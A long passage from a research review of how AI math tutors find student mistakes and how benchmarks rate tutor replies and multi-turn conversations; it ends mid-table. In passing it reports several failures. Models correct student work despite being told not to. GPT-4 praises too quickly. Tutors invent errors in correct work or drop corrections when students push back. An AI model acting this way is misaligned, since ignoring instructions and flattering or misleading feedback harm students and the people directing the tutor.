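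Neither study asked a model to draw the cross-section a student needs, and a neat but incorrect drawing can mislead the student. In the right cross-section of the cone, the cube appears as a rectangle about 2.91 wide and 2.06 high. A tutor that draws a square inside the triangle, because a cube has square faces, leads the student to an edge length of 2.4 instead of 2.06. Code has an advantage over a generated image because a program can check the coordinates before the student sees the figure. At a height of 2.06, the triangle's sloping sides are about 1.46 from the axis, so the program should check that the rectangle's top corners are too. It also has to check that the rectangle's width is √2 times its height, because the top corners of the incorrect square also lie on the sloping sides.

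## Tests of finding a student's mistake

Researchers give a model a problem and a student's solution, then ask whether the solution is right, which step is the first wrong one, or what misconception led to the mistake.

Suppose a student has to find the remainder when 17 × 25 is divided by 6, and writes:

1. 17 leaves remainder 5.
2. 25 leaves remainder 4.
3. 5 × 4 = 20.
4. 20 leaves remainder 2.

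The correct answer is 5. Step 2 is the first wrong step, because the remainder should be 1 (25 = 4 × 6 + 1). Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from step 2, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such steps are right or wrong, so most tests cover only the first error. The student seems to have written the quotient, 4, instead of the remainder. The student handled 17 correctly, which suggests a slip rather than a misunderstanding, but a tutor would need to see another division to be sure.

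### Why solving the problem is not enough

A tutor can check a student's final answer by comparing it with its own, but to find the first wrong step, it has to follow reasoning it would not have used and notice where that reasoning fails. *MalruleLib* (2026) tests a closely related skill, working out a student's faulty procedure from limited evidence and applying it to a new problem. Models were far better at solving problems than at predicting the student's wrong answers. The paper suggests that training data contain plenty of correct reasoning but few examples of someone applying a wrong rule consistently.

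Strong models may also correct a student's work even when told not to. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models flawed solutions with the final answer removed and told them to finish the work without fixing anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached the student's answer 70.2% of the time after special training. Tutors do not have to imitate mistakes, but a model that corrects a step as it reads may miss the student's error.

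*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gives an example in which an older model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, was asked to correct a student's solution. It left the first wrong step unchanged, although it could solve the whole problem by itself, including that step. Even when given a correct solution, most models struggled to find the exact step where the student went wrong.

Human teachers also need more than knowledge of the subject. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites research in science education in which students learned more from teachers who could predict the most common wrong answers.

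### Locating the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* is the best-known test of this skill. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written to problems ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that it had none. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30%, which probably removed many of the solutions that were hardest to judge.

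*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) used this test to compare how well GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve problems with how well they assess solutions. Each model solved 800 problems and, separately, assessed a solution to each one. Half the problems were school word problems from GSM8K, and half were competition problems from the MATH dataset.

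| | GPT-4, school | GPT-5, school | GPT-4, competition | GPT-5, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 94.9% | 97.4% | 29.8% | 30.5% |
| Assessed correctly, if it had solved the problem | 48.6% | 50.2% | 61.5% | 70.5% |
| Assessed correctly, if it had not | 6.6% | 16.1% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Assessed correctly, solutions with an error | 4.7% | 4.8% | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| Assessed correctly, solutions without an error | 91.2% | 97.1% | 72.9% | 87.4% |

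*A correct assessment gives the number of the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. Averages or pooled results of three runs.*

Both models assessed solutions much better when they had solved the problem themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem helps a model assess solutions to it but does not guarantee a correct assessment. The difference could also arise because hard problems tend to have more faulty solutions, on which the models scored far lower than on correct ones. The models would then do worse on hard problems even if solving a problem did not help them assess solutions to it. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty may affect both solving and assessment.

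They also measured the gap between solving and assessing, which is the percentage of problems a model solved minus its combined assessment score. That score is low if the model does badly on either faulty or correct solutions. On school problems, the gap was 86 points for GPT-4 and 88 for GPT-5. On competition problems, it was 12 points for GPT-4 and 17 for GPT-5.

The reported gaps on school problems are almost certainly too large. GPT-5 located the first error in 4.8% of the faulty solutions, but marking a step at random would be right about a fifth of the time, because these solutions had about five steps on average. On the same 400 school solutions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, located the first error in 70.0% of the faulty ones, and o1-mini in 88.9%.

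One of the study's examples suggests an explanation. A solution for tan 315° wrongly states that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 identified this mistake but placed it in step 3, and it got no credit because the answer key counts steps from 0 and calls it step 2. If the models often counted from 1, they would lose marks on nearly every error they found and none on correct solutions, which is the pattern in the table. The study does not report how often this happened, though it warns that its exact-match scoring may be too strict. GPT-5's solving score of 30.5% on competition problems also looks too low, perhaps because the checker rejected correct answers written in a different form.

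Some of the mistakes GPT-4 pointed out were real. In a problem about good and bad days in a month, it found a counting error in a late step but missed an earlier one. A student who corrected only the late step would still have a wrong solution. o1-mini's results are better evidence of what a reasoning model can do, although it is also old. Its accuracy on faulty solutions to competition problems was lower, at 83.5%. Models wrote all the solutions, and they may make different mistakes from students.

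### Solving skill and teaching skill

*MathTutorBench*, by Macina and colleagues, has three tests of how well a model understands a student: judging whether a solution is right, finding the first mistake, and reaching the correct answer after a student has proposed a wrong one. The wrong solutions came from a language model, GPT-3.5.

| Model | Solves problems | Judges solutions | Locates first mistake | Recovers from a wrong attempt | Replies preferred to a teacher's |
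|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| SocraticLM | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

*Five of the eight models, all now superseded. Scores run from 0 to 1. The paper's text refers to GPT-4o mini where its results table has GPT-4o.*

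Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of the word problems by itself but only 19% when the conversation already contained a student's wrong attempt. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped much less. The scores do not show whether Llama accepted the student's wrong answer, as a tutor might when a student objects, or failed for some other reason.

The researchers describe a trade-off between mathematical skill and teaching skill. SocraticLM is Qwen2.5-Math with extra training on tutoring conversations. That training raised the score for its replies from 0.06 to 0.39, but it lowered the model's solving score and left it almost unable to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A tutor like this may ask good questions about the wrong step. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, scored best or tied for best in four of the table's five columns.

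### Naming the misconception

As in the cube-and-sphere problem earlier, two students can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. For example, both might say that 50 divided by 8 leaves a remainder of 6. One correctly finds that 50 = 6 × 8 + 2 but confuses the quotient with the remainder. The other counts up from 50 to the next multiple of 8, which is 56. The first needs to know which number in the division is the remainder, and the second needs to see why the multiple of 8 must not be larger than 50.

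Ikram and colleagues looked on a larger scale for wrong answers that have more than one possible explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote twelve possible explanations for each wrong answer to a set of word problems. Other models then removed explanations that were unrealistic, repetitive or did not lead to the student's answer. Of the 1,848 questions that still had an explanation, 52.6% had at least two different ones. No students or teachers checked the explanations, so the figure is only a rough indication of how often a wrong answer is ambiguous.

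A tutor can ask for the student's working, but it may not get much. According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), most student messages in a trial of Khanmigo were one or two words long. The tutor may need to ask a question such as "What is the largest multiple of 8 that is not more than 50?" to find out whether the student who typed "6" counted up to 56 or confused the two numbers. A student who counted up to 56 learns something from answering it, while one who confused the two numbers will easily answer 48, and the tutor then knows to ask about the quotient.

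*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that noticing an error and naming its cause are separate skills. The researchers tested five small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 220 examples of student errors. For each example, the model had to choose the right misconception from a list of 55, mostly from school algebra. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 54.5% of the time, far above the 2% expected from guessing but too low for a tutor to rely on its answers without checking them. Procedural errors were easier to name than conceptual ones.

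Of the five models, Mistral 7B was the best at telling correct work from incorrect work in a test that contained both. It was the worst at naming misconceptions, getting at most 25.5% right with any of five prompting methods. Five models are too few to measure how closely the two skills are related, but a model that scores well at spotting mistakes can still score poorly at naming misconceptions.

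Larger models are probably better at finding a student's mistake. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models and found that they often recognised misconceptions well when given all the relevant evidence, but fell short of professional standards when tutoring over several turns.

### Missing a mistake behind a right answer

A student can reach the right answer by using a false rule. Suppose a student has to find the remainder when 146 is divided by 4 and writes, "The last digit is 6, and 6 leaves remainder 2, so the answer is 2." The answer is correct, since 146 = 36 × 4 + 2, but the rule works here only because the tens digit is even, which makes 140 a multiple of 4. For 156 the rule also gives 2, but the remainder is 0, since 156 = 39 × 4. A tutor that only compares answers will praise the student's work on 146 and miss the false rule.

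In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 real student responses from the mathematics platform Eedi. Experts had labelled 343 of them, about 1.6%, as right answers with flawed reasoning. For example, a student might work out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". That gives the right answer, −3, but the same method would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is 3.

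The researchers tested five models on 61 of these cases. Gemini 3 Flash, the best overall, caught 84%, though with so few cases its true rate could be from about 72% to 91%. T5, a small older model that they trained on Eedi responses, caught 57% even though it recognised 98% of the wrong answers. It seems to have learned to treat a right answer as proof of right reasoning.

Gemini also flagged 6% of the responses that were correct throughout. Because flawed reasoning behind right answers is rare, even this low rate produces more false alarms than real detections. The researchers estimate 4.3 false alarms per detection, but that figure treats all the other responses as correct work, including the 38% with wrong answers. Out of 1,000 typical responses, about 16 would have a right answer with flawed reasoning, and Gemini would catch about 14. It would also flag about 36 of the 600 fully correct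 responses, or 2.6 false alarms per detection. That is still too many for a tutor to correct every flagged student, but asking each one a short follow-up question would do little harm.

Question writers can prevent many of these cases. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of them, because a common mistake happened to give the right answer with the numbers chosen. A teacher testing remainders modulo 4, for example, could ask about 156 instead of 146.

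Models can also miss a student's mistake by misreading a picture of the work. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) examined vision models' wrong answers to questions about images of students' solutions. When the solution contained an error, roughly a third of the wrong answers would have been right for a correct solution to the same problem. In those cases the model may be describing what a solution usually looks like instead of what is in the image.

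### Finding a mistake in correct work

A tutor can also make the opposite error and correct a student who was right. Suppose a student must find the remainder when 98 × 99 is divided by 100 and writes, "98 is −2 and 99 is −1, so the answer is (−2) × (−1) = 2." The answer is correct, since 98 × 99 = 9702, and the method is valid because 98 is congruent to −2 modulo 100 and 99 to −1. A tutor that expects long multiplication might object that 98 does not equal −2, or that a remainder cannot be negative. The student's notation is loose, but the method is much faster than long multiplication. A good reply would accept the answer and perhaps show the student how to write 98 ≡ −2 (mod 100).

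A guide for human raters in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) requires that a tutor not invent errors when the student's solution is already correct. Many tests cannot check for this because they contain only wrong solutions, so a model that always reports a mistake gets a perfect score.

Lee and colleagues showed that testing models only on wrong responses can be misleading. On two sets made up entirely of wrong responses, all five small models did better when they saw the whole conversation instead of only the student's last message. On a set in which three quarters of the responses were correct, all five did worse with the whole conversation. On average they recognised 44% of the correct responses from the last message alone, but only 20% from the whole conversation. Their improvement on the other two sets came mostly from calling more responses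 wrong, whether or not they were.

The same problem appears in the Eedi test, where Llama 3.1 8B caught as many cases of flawed reasoning as Gemini did but wrongly flagged about 45% of the sound responses. Gemini's average accuracy across the three kinds of response fell slightly, from 87.6% to 86.2%, when it had more time to reason.

Some false alarms happen because the model doesn't know what the student is allowed to assume. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), researchers asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to review reference solutions from a first-year university course. Most of its feedback was correct, and it found several real errors. Many of its other objections concerned missing context, such as whether students could use prime factorisations to describe greatest common divisors and least common multiples. Listing the allowed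 assumptions in the prompt largely prevented these objections. A school could likewise tell the tutor which methods a class has learned, as long as it also tells the tutor to accept other valid ones.

### Checking the steps before replying

The main remedy that researchers have tested is to have the system check the student's solution step by step, then use its findings to write a reply. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, tried three versions of the checking stage. In the first, a model put the error into a broad category such as "careless" or "misinterpret". In the second, it described the error in its own words. In the third, a program matched each of the student's steps with the most similar step in a reference solution.

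Teachers then rated the replies in 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them.

| How the reply was produced | Points to the cause of the mistake | Factually correct | Gives a usable next step without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no separate check | 30.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with an error category | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-3.5, with a written description | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |
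| GPT-3.5, with matched steps | 57.5% | 60.0% | 27.5% |
| Human teacher | 35.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% |

When GPT-3.5 was given a written description of the error, 25 of its 40 replies were factually correct, compared with 15 without a check. A category alone did not help, probably because a label such as "careless" does not identify which line to discuss. Teachers who rated the same replies agreed only slightly more often than chance, and they rated fewer than half of the human teachers' replies correct. Because the ratings are this noisy and GPT-3.5 is very old, the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

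The check can also mislead the tutor. Teachers judged 20 of 28 replies written by Llama 3 70B factually correct when the description of the student's error was right, but only 4 of 12 when it was wrong. Descriptions tended to be worse for longer problems.

A reference solution made checking much more accurate. Llama 3 70B's score for judging whether a solution was right rose from 0.66 to 0.89, and its score for finding the first wrong step rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The second gain is probably smaller because a model with the reference solution can judge most solutions by comparing final answers, but it still has to read the steps to find the mistake. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports that most models did better still when they first wrote a corrected version of the student's own solution, which stays closer to the student's method than the reference solution does.

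It is less clear that a better diagnosis leads to better tutoring. Lee and colleagues gave their five small tutors the student's actual misconception, a wrong one of the same general type, or none. Each tutor then taught a student simulated by GPT-5 mini, which had to solve a new problem afterwards. The simulated student succeeded 76.6% of the time when the tutor had the right misconception, 80.8% when it had the wrong one, and 78.5% when it had none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The tutors may not have used the information, or the simulated student may have recovered after almost any sensible explanation. A real student who confuses quotients with remainders might not recover so easily.

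## Ratings of single tutor replies

Researchers usually test tutor replies by stopping a tutoring conversation just after the student makes a mistake. Several models and human tutors each write the next message, and raters judge the messages without seeing what happens next. The tutors all answer the same student, so none benefits from easier problems.

Researchers often rate several features of each tutor reply, because a single score would hide differences like those between the three replies below. The student in the previous section had to find the remainder of 17 × 25 on division by 6 and wrote that 25 leaves remainder 4. "Good try, but check your work" is friendly but does not show where the error is. "25 leaves remainder 1, so the answer is 5" corrects the error but leaves the student nothing to do. "What is left of 25 after you take away four 6s?" shows the student which step is wrong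 and lets them fix it.

### Eight questions about a reply

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) combined the criteria of earlier studies into eight questions about a tutor's reply: whether it recognises the mistake, shows where the mistake is, reveals the final answer, gives correct and relevant guidance, makes clear what the student should do next, is consistent with what the student has said, has an encouraging tone, and sounds natural.

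They applied these questions to MRBench, a set of 192 conversations. Sixty came from chats between tutors and real elementary-school pupils, and in the other 132 a language model played the student. Seven models replied to every conversation. The four raters had postgraduate degrees in computer science but were not required to have teaching experience.

| Tutor | Recognises the mistake | Shows where it is | Withholds the answer | Guides correctly | Makes the next step clear | Sounds encouraging |
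|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 76% | 63% | 91% | 67% | 76% | 92% |
| Human novices | 43% | 17% | 80% | 12% | 2% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94% | 84% | 81% | 77% | 74% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 84% | 53% | 76% | 46% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet | 85% | 70% | 95% | 59% | 61% | 55% |
| Phi-3 | 29% | 26% | 74% | 18% | 12% | 45% |

*Share of replies with the desired rating, for six of the eight questions and four of the seven models. Novices replied only to the 60 conversations with real pupils.*

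GPT-4 recognised nearly every mistake but gave away the answer almost half the time, which often left the student with no next step. Llama 3.1 405B was better balanced and did about as well as the human experts on most questions. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking is out of date.

The experts' scores for recognising mistakes may be too low, because raters could judge only what a reply showed. A tutor who writes "24 × 10 = ?" may know exactly what went wrong without mentioning it. Maurya and colleagues cite this reply as one that offers a clear next step but no guidance.

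Only one of the eight questions, the one about guidance, requires correctness, and even that one doesn't cover the truth of the whole reply. A reply that contains a false statement can therefore still do well on the other seven.

### Sharing desserts among seven people

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to write programs that rate tutor replies. The organisers extended MRBench and used four of its eight questions, labelling each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on whether it recognised the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made the next step clear.

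The programs did worst on a conversation about division. A family of 7 shares 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". All three numbers are multiples of 7, so each person gets 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies. The student instead adds everything to get 126, divides by 7 to get 18, and splits 18 into three equal parts, giving each person 6 of each dessert. That would take 42 brownies, but there are only 21. After a hint, the student works out 6, 9 and 3 but rejects this answer because the numbers are not the same.

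GPT-4 replied that 6, 9 and 3 was correct and explained how to read the question. The organisers labelled this reply "no" on all four questions. The human expert replied that each person just needed a share and that the answer "should be 18", which is the total number of desserts per person and doesn't answer the question. The organisers gave that reply a "yes" for locating the mistake and "to some extent" for recognising it. GPT-4 was too quick to praise a student who had just rejected the right answer, but its mathematics was correct, unlike the expert's. This case is unusual because the problem's wording is ambiguous, so it can't show how often replies with wrong mathematics get good labels.

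### How experts and models write

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) covers 2,444 replies by experts, novices and the same seven models. It uses the competition's replies and labels, so its quality scores don't independently confirm the earlier results. It combines the four labels into one score and compares replies to the same student message. Experts scored well above novices, and the larger models came close to the experts on average. The experts' greatest advantage was in making the next step clear.

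Programs then measured how the replies were written. Compared with the experts, the models wrote longer, more polite and less readable replies, and were less likely to press students to check an answer or explain their reasoning. Replies that pressed for accuracy tended to get higher ratings, while more polite replies got slightly lower ones. Length made no clear difference to the ratings.

The politeness result came mainly from the question about next steps. "That is a good try" is polite but gives the student nothing to do. In other replies, the tutor praised the student and then pointed to a particular calculation, so a tutor can be kind and still correct the student.

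The program that detected pressing for accuracy was weak. In a check on 50 replies with extreme scores, it got 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It may have detected some other feature of good replies, so the link between pressing for accuracy and quality is uncertain.

### A blind comparison by teachers

Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, asked people with teaching experience to compare human and model tutors without telling them that a model was involved. The 35 raters reported their own experience, and nobody verified it. Five raters judged each of the 210 pairs of conversations, seeing only the first five turns of each conversation. They chose the better tutor on conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding (helping students reach an answer themselves).

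The model tutor was MWPTutor, which adds fixed rules to GPT-4 to prevent incorrect feedback. It received more votes than the human tutor on all four qualities, although its lead on engagement could be due to chance. The leads were small. The largest, on empathy, averaged 0.65 votes out of five.

The human tutors worked under poor conditions, since they knew that their student was a language model, had no spelling checker, and earned nothing extra for being kind or engaging. The result also conflicts with the MRBench ratings, in which human experts sounded encouraging far more often than any model. The studies used different models and questions, so neither supports a general claim about which kind of tutor is warmer.

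Raters also did not see the student's initial wrong solution, so they could not tell whether MWPTutor was reasonable to start again. They rated MWPTutor as more engaging than the human tutor when it continued from the student's correct steps, but they preferred the human when MWPTutor started again because none of the student's work matched a stored solution. They also rated MWPTutor as more concise overall, although its conversations had more messages in 135 of the 210 pairs. A good general impression may have influenced their answers to specific questions.

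The researchers chose MWPTutor because GPT-4o, guided only by a prompt, made too many mistakes. Six of the 30 GPT-4o conversations they examined had a problem, such as a wrong answer or meaningless text. Yet in a smaller comparison on 30 problems, raters clearly preferred GPT-4o to the human tutors on all four qualities. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues warn that GPT-4o "sacrifices correctness" to achieve this.

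In one of these conversations, the problem is about a boy who has 13 Lego sets and sells some of them for $15 each. He spends $160 on video games and has $5 left. He earned $165 by selling 11 sets, so he has 2 left. The student answered 11, the number sold. GPT-4o wrote several lines of nonsense, concluded that 13 − 2 = 11, and ended the conversation.

Raters scored four qualities, none of which covered correctness, and they could not see errors after the fifth turn. Current models are much less likely to produce nonsense like this, but raters using the same method would still miss a wrong answer near the end of a pleasant conversation.

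### Giving the tutor the answer

A poor reply may come from weak mathematics or weak teaching. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* describes an experiment that partly separates the two. The researchers trained small Qwen models to write tutor replies. Some models saw only the conversation, while others also received a reference solution, a flag stating whether the student's solution was correct, or both. GPT-5 then checked 1,000 replies from each trained model for false statements, including invented details about the problem or the student's work.

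| Information given to the tutor | 4B model, all students | 8B model, all students | 8B model, student wrong | 8B model, student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 43.1% | 46.3% | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| With the flag | 56.1% | 55.6% | 35.9% | 73.7% |
| With the reference solution | 48.6% | 49.7% | 26.5% | 71.0% |
| With both | 55.7% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 78.1% |

*Share of replies without false statements, after the first stage of training, in which the models imitated good replies. 4B and 8B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.*

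The flag helped more than the reference solution, apparently because these small models did not reliably compare the student's final answer with the reference.

Giving the 8B model the solution and a verdict on the student's answer reduced its share of faulty replies from 53.7% to 40.3%. Errors in solving the problem or judging the student's answer therefore seem to account for about a quarter of its faulty replies.

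GPT-5 attributed about 60% of the remaining faults to misstating the problem or the student's work, rather than to poor choices about how to teach. A tutor that misquotes a number can confuse a student even if its solution is correct and its hint is otherwise sensible.

In a second stage of training, the models learned to prefer the better of two replies. When the researchers added 20,000 pairs in which the worse reply contained altered numbers, the 8B model's share of replies without false statements rose from 60.1% to 70.1%. However, adding only the flag at this stage lowered the 8B model's score from 48.4% to 39.2%.

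GPT-5 scored 96.2%. It graded its own replies, but the researchers thought the score might also reflect real accuracy. Its main weakness was revealing too much of the solution. In one problem, Max has 8 children. Two of them have 5 children each, and the other 6 have as many children as Max does. There are 6 × 8 + 2 × 5 = 58 grandchildren, but the student subtracted 1 from 8 and got 52. GPT-5 pointed out the error and then wrote out the whole solution. The best 8B model quoted the student's step and asked, "Why did you do that?"

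In 35 conversations, human raters preferred the 8B model's reply to GPT-5's 54.3% of the time. The split is too even and the sample too small to show which was better. The most common complaints about GPT-5 were that it revealed the answer and gave the student less help with reasoning. These are teaching failures, whereas the small models often got basic facts wrong. A direct instruction to withhold the answer might help a strong model. The prompt used to train the small models asked them to guide mistaken students but did not forbid giving the answer.

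### Programs that rate replies

Human rating is slow, so developers want programs to do it. More than 50 teams entered the 2025 competition, which tested their programs on 1,547 replies. The main measure was macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A label's F1 score combines how often the program is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds.

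| Question | Accuracy of always giving the most common label | Best accuracy | Best macro F1 | Best macro F1 with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 73.6% | 88.0% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Shows where it is | 58.1% | 76.8% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gives guidance | 53.1% | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Makes the next step clear | 49.2% | 75.6% | 0.71 | 0.87 |

*Best result by any team on each measure. The last column treats "yes" and "to some extent" as one label.*

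Guidance was the hardest question, probably because tutors can help in so many ways. Much of the difficulty came from the middle label, "to some extent", since scores rose sharply when the organisers merged it with "yes". *MSA at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Hikal, Basem and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that came first on guidance. It combined five trained models and, when they disagreed, favoured labels that kept "to some extent" about as common as in the development data. The winning run had the highest macro F1 of the team's runs on guidance but was slightly less accurate than another (66.1% against 67.3%).

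Programs may also rely on a tutor's style when rating replies. One program was right 96.6% of the time when identifying which of nine tutors had written a reply. A program that can recognise a weak tutor's style could give that tutor's replies low ratings without checking the mathematics. Kochmar and colleagues also found that the programs' ratings differed from the human labels on 37% of the experts' replies, but only 20% of GPT-4's.

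*GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 combinations of open models and training methods on the competition's development data. The best macro F1 was 0.77 for judging whether a reply recognised a mistake, but only 0.53 for judging whether it located the mistake. The 0.77 is not directly comparable with the competition's 0.72, partly because the data for judging recognition came from a pool that included about 200 invented replies.

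Letting a model reason before rating did not help. Without extra training, Qwen3-14B's score on recognising mistakes fell from 0.62 to 0.52 when it reasoned first. After training on the original data, the reasoning version often solved the student's problem instead of rating the reply.

### How far raters agree

People do not fully agree either. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.71 among the MRBench raters and 0.64 among the competition's organisers on a shared sample. In the blind comparison by teachers, it was only 0.11 to 0.25, depending on which quality they were judging. Trained raters can often agree on whether a reply shows where a mistake is, but whether one tutor is more engaging than another is more a matter of taste.

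Early automatic judges were poor. On MRBench, the ratings of two language models mostly correlated negatively with human ratings. In the 2026 training study, agreement with human preferences was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for LoMTL, a small model trained to rate tutor replies. Agreement among the study's human raters was 0.55 on a related measure.

The two judges still disagreed widely about particular tutors. GPT-5 found a clear next step in 76% of its own replies, while LoMTL found one in only 20% of them. The researchers read the replies and found that GPT-5 often gave the full solution, which supports the lower rating. LoMTL, however, found a clear next step in 92% of replies by SocraticLM, a tutor trained to ask questions, though many of those questions had little to do with the student's mistake. For example, SocraticLM asked a student who had miscounted Max's grandchildren how many children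 Max has, a number given in the problem.

Vague questions can pass a check for false statements because they contain so few claims. About half of SocraticLM's replies passed, and the researchers think this was partly because it avoided discussing the student's error. Replies therefore also need to be rated on whether they address the mistake.

The training study checked correctness first and rated teaching only in the replies that passed. This prevents a friendly tone from making up for wrong mathematics, but it can make weak models look better than they are. By GPT-5's ratings, an untrained GPT-4.1-nano gave good guidance in 93% of its replies that passed, compared with 90% for GPT-5. But only 16% of GPT-4.1-nano's replies to mistaken students had passed, compared with 97% of GPT-5's. The study also used the same judges to compare pairs of replies on a smaller set. There it avoided this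 problem by giving any reply with false statements a score of zero instead of leaving it out.

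## Tests of longer conversations and of students who push back

A language model tutor generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages, so a mistake in one message can reappear in later ones. A student can also argue with a correction until the tutor withdraws it. Rating single replies rarely reveals either problem.

### Correct answers in flawed conversations

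Gupta and colleagues studied algebra tutoring conversations with five OpenAI models, all now superseded. Of these conversations, 88.6% reached the right final answer, but only 56.6% were free of errors. The models had each tried 110 problems without a student and got 85.5% right on average, so they did not get worse at algebra when they tutored.

The gap comes mostly from a stricter standard, under which one false statement failed a whole conversation. If each tutor message independently had a 5.5% chance of containing an error, only about 57% of conversations with ten tutor messages would be free of errors.

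The standard for good teaching was much easier to meet, and 90% of the conversations passed. Two reviewers scored each conversation from one to four on five qualities, such as clarity and encouragement, and a total of 11 out of 20 was enough to pass. Mathematical correctness was not one of the five qualities. GPT-4 had the fewest correct final answers, 25 out of 30, but 28 of its conversations counted as good teaching.

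The 56.6% figure is approximate. For o1-preview, one reviewer found 22 error-free conversations and the other found 15. The paper reports the reviewers' agreement as 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the highest value consistent with its counts is about 0.76.

The evaluators, who played the student and asked for hints instead of the answer, may also have helped the models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the exchange of messages let the models refine their answers. A student who is still learning algebra may accept a doubtful step that someone who knows algebra could question.

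### A harder question each time

Many tutoring sessions move from one problem to a related one. For example, a session might start with the remainder when 50 is divided by 8, which is 2. The student might then need the smallest number to add to 50 to reach a multiple of 8, which is 6, and finally the next number after 50 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by both 8 and 6, which is 74. A tutor that gives 6 as the first remainder may subtract it from 8 and get the second answer wrong too.

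*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of longer conversations in KMP-Bench, a benchmark based on school mathematics up to grade 8. A model solves one problem and then two harder follow-ups, with its earlier solutions still in the conversation. On the third problem, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 91.2% of the time, GPT-4o 84.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 50.1%.

These scores don't show whether accuracy fell during the conversation, because the paper reports only the third round. The third problem is also harder by design, so a drop could be due to either the harder problem or the longer conversation. Gemini may have had an advantage, since it wrote the follow-up problems and their solutions. The researchers then kept only problems that most models in a group could solve, which probably raised all the models' scores.

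In another part of KMP-Bench, the model continues a prepared conversation by writing the tutor's next message. Gemini 2.0 Flash is again the judge and compares that message with a reference reply. Qwen2.5-Math-72B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B did about equally well on the follow-up problems (83.2% and 82.2%), but the specialised model's messages beat the reference 31.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the general model's.

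The researchers also read 676 messages from DeepSeek-V3 that had lost to the reference. They attributed only 4.8% of the losses to factual errors. About a third of the messages gave too much or too little help, and about half avoided the task. For example, when told to set a practice problem, the tutor would ask whether the student wanted one.

### A problem that arrives in pieces

Students do not always type out a whole problem in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy models lose when they receive the information gradually. In one of its problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will need to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

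In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals the other facts one at a time. If the melting comes last, a model that answers too early will have written 3 hours and must now abandon that answer. It may instead add time to it, reasoning that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That total leaves out the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

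The researchers used GPT-4o mini to play the user and ran each conversation ten times with each of 15 models. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. To check that the new wording was not causing the errors, they also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list.

| Model | Original problem | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
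|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
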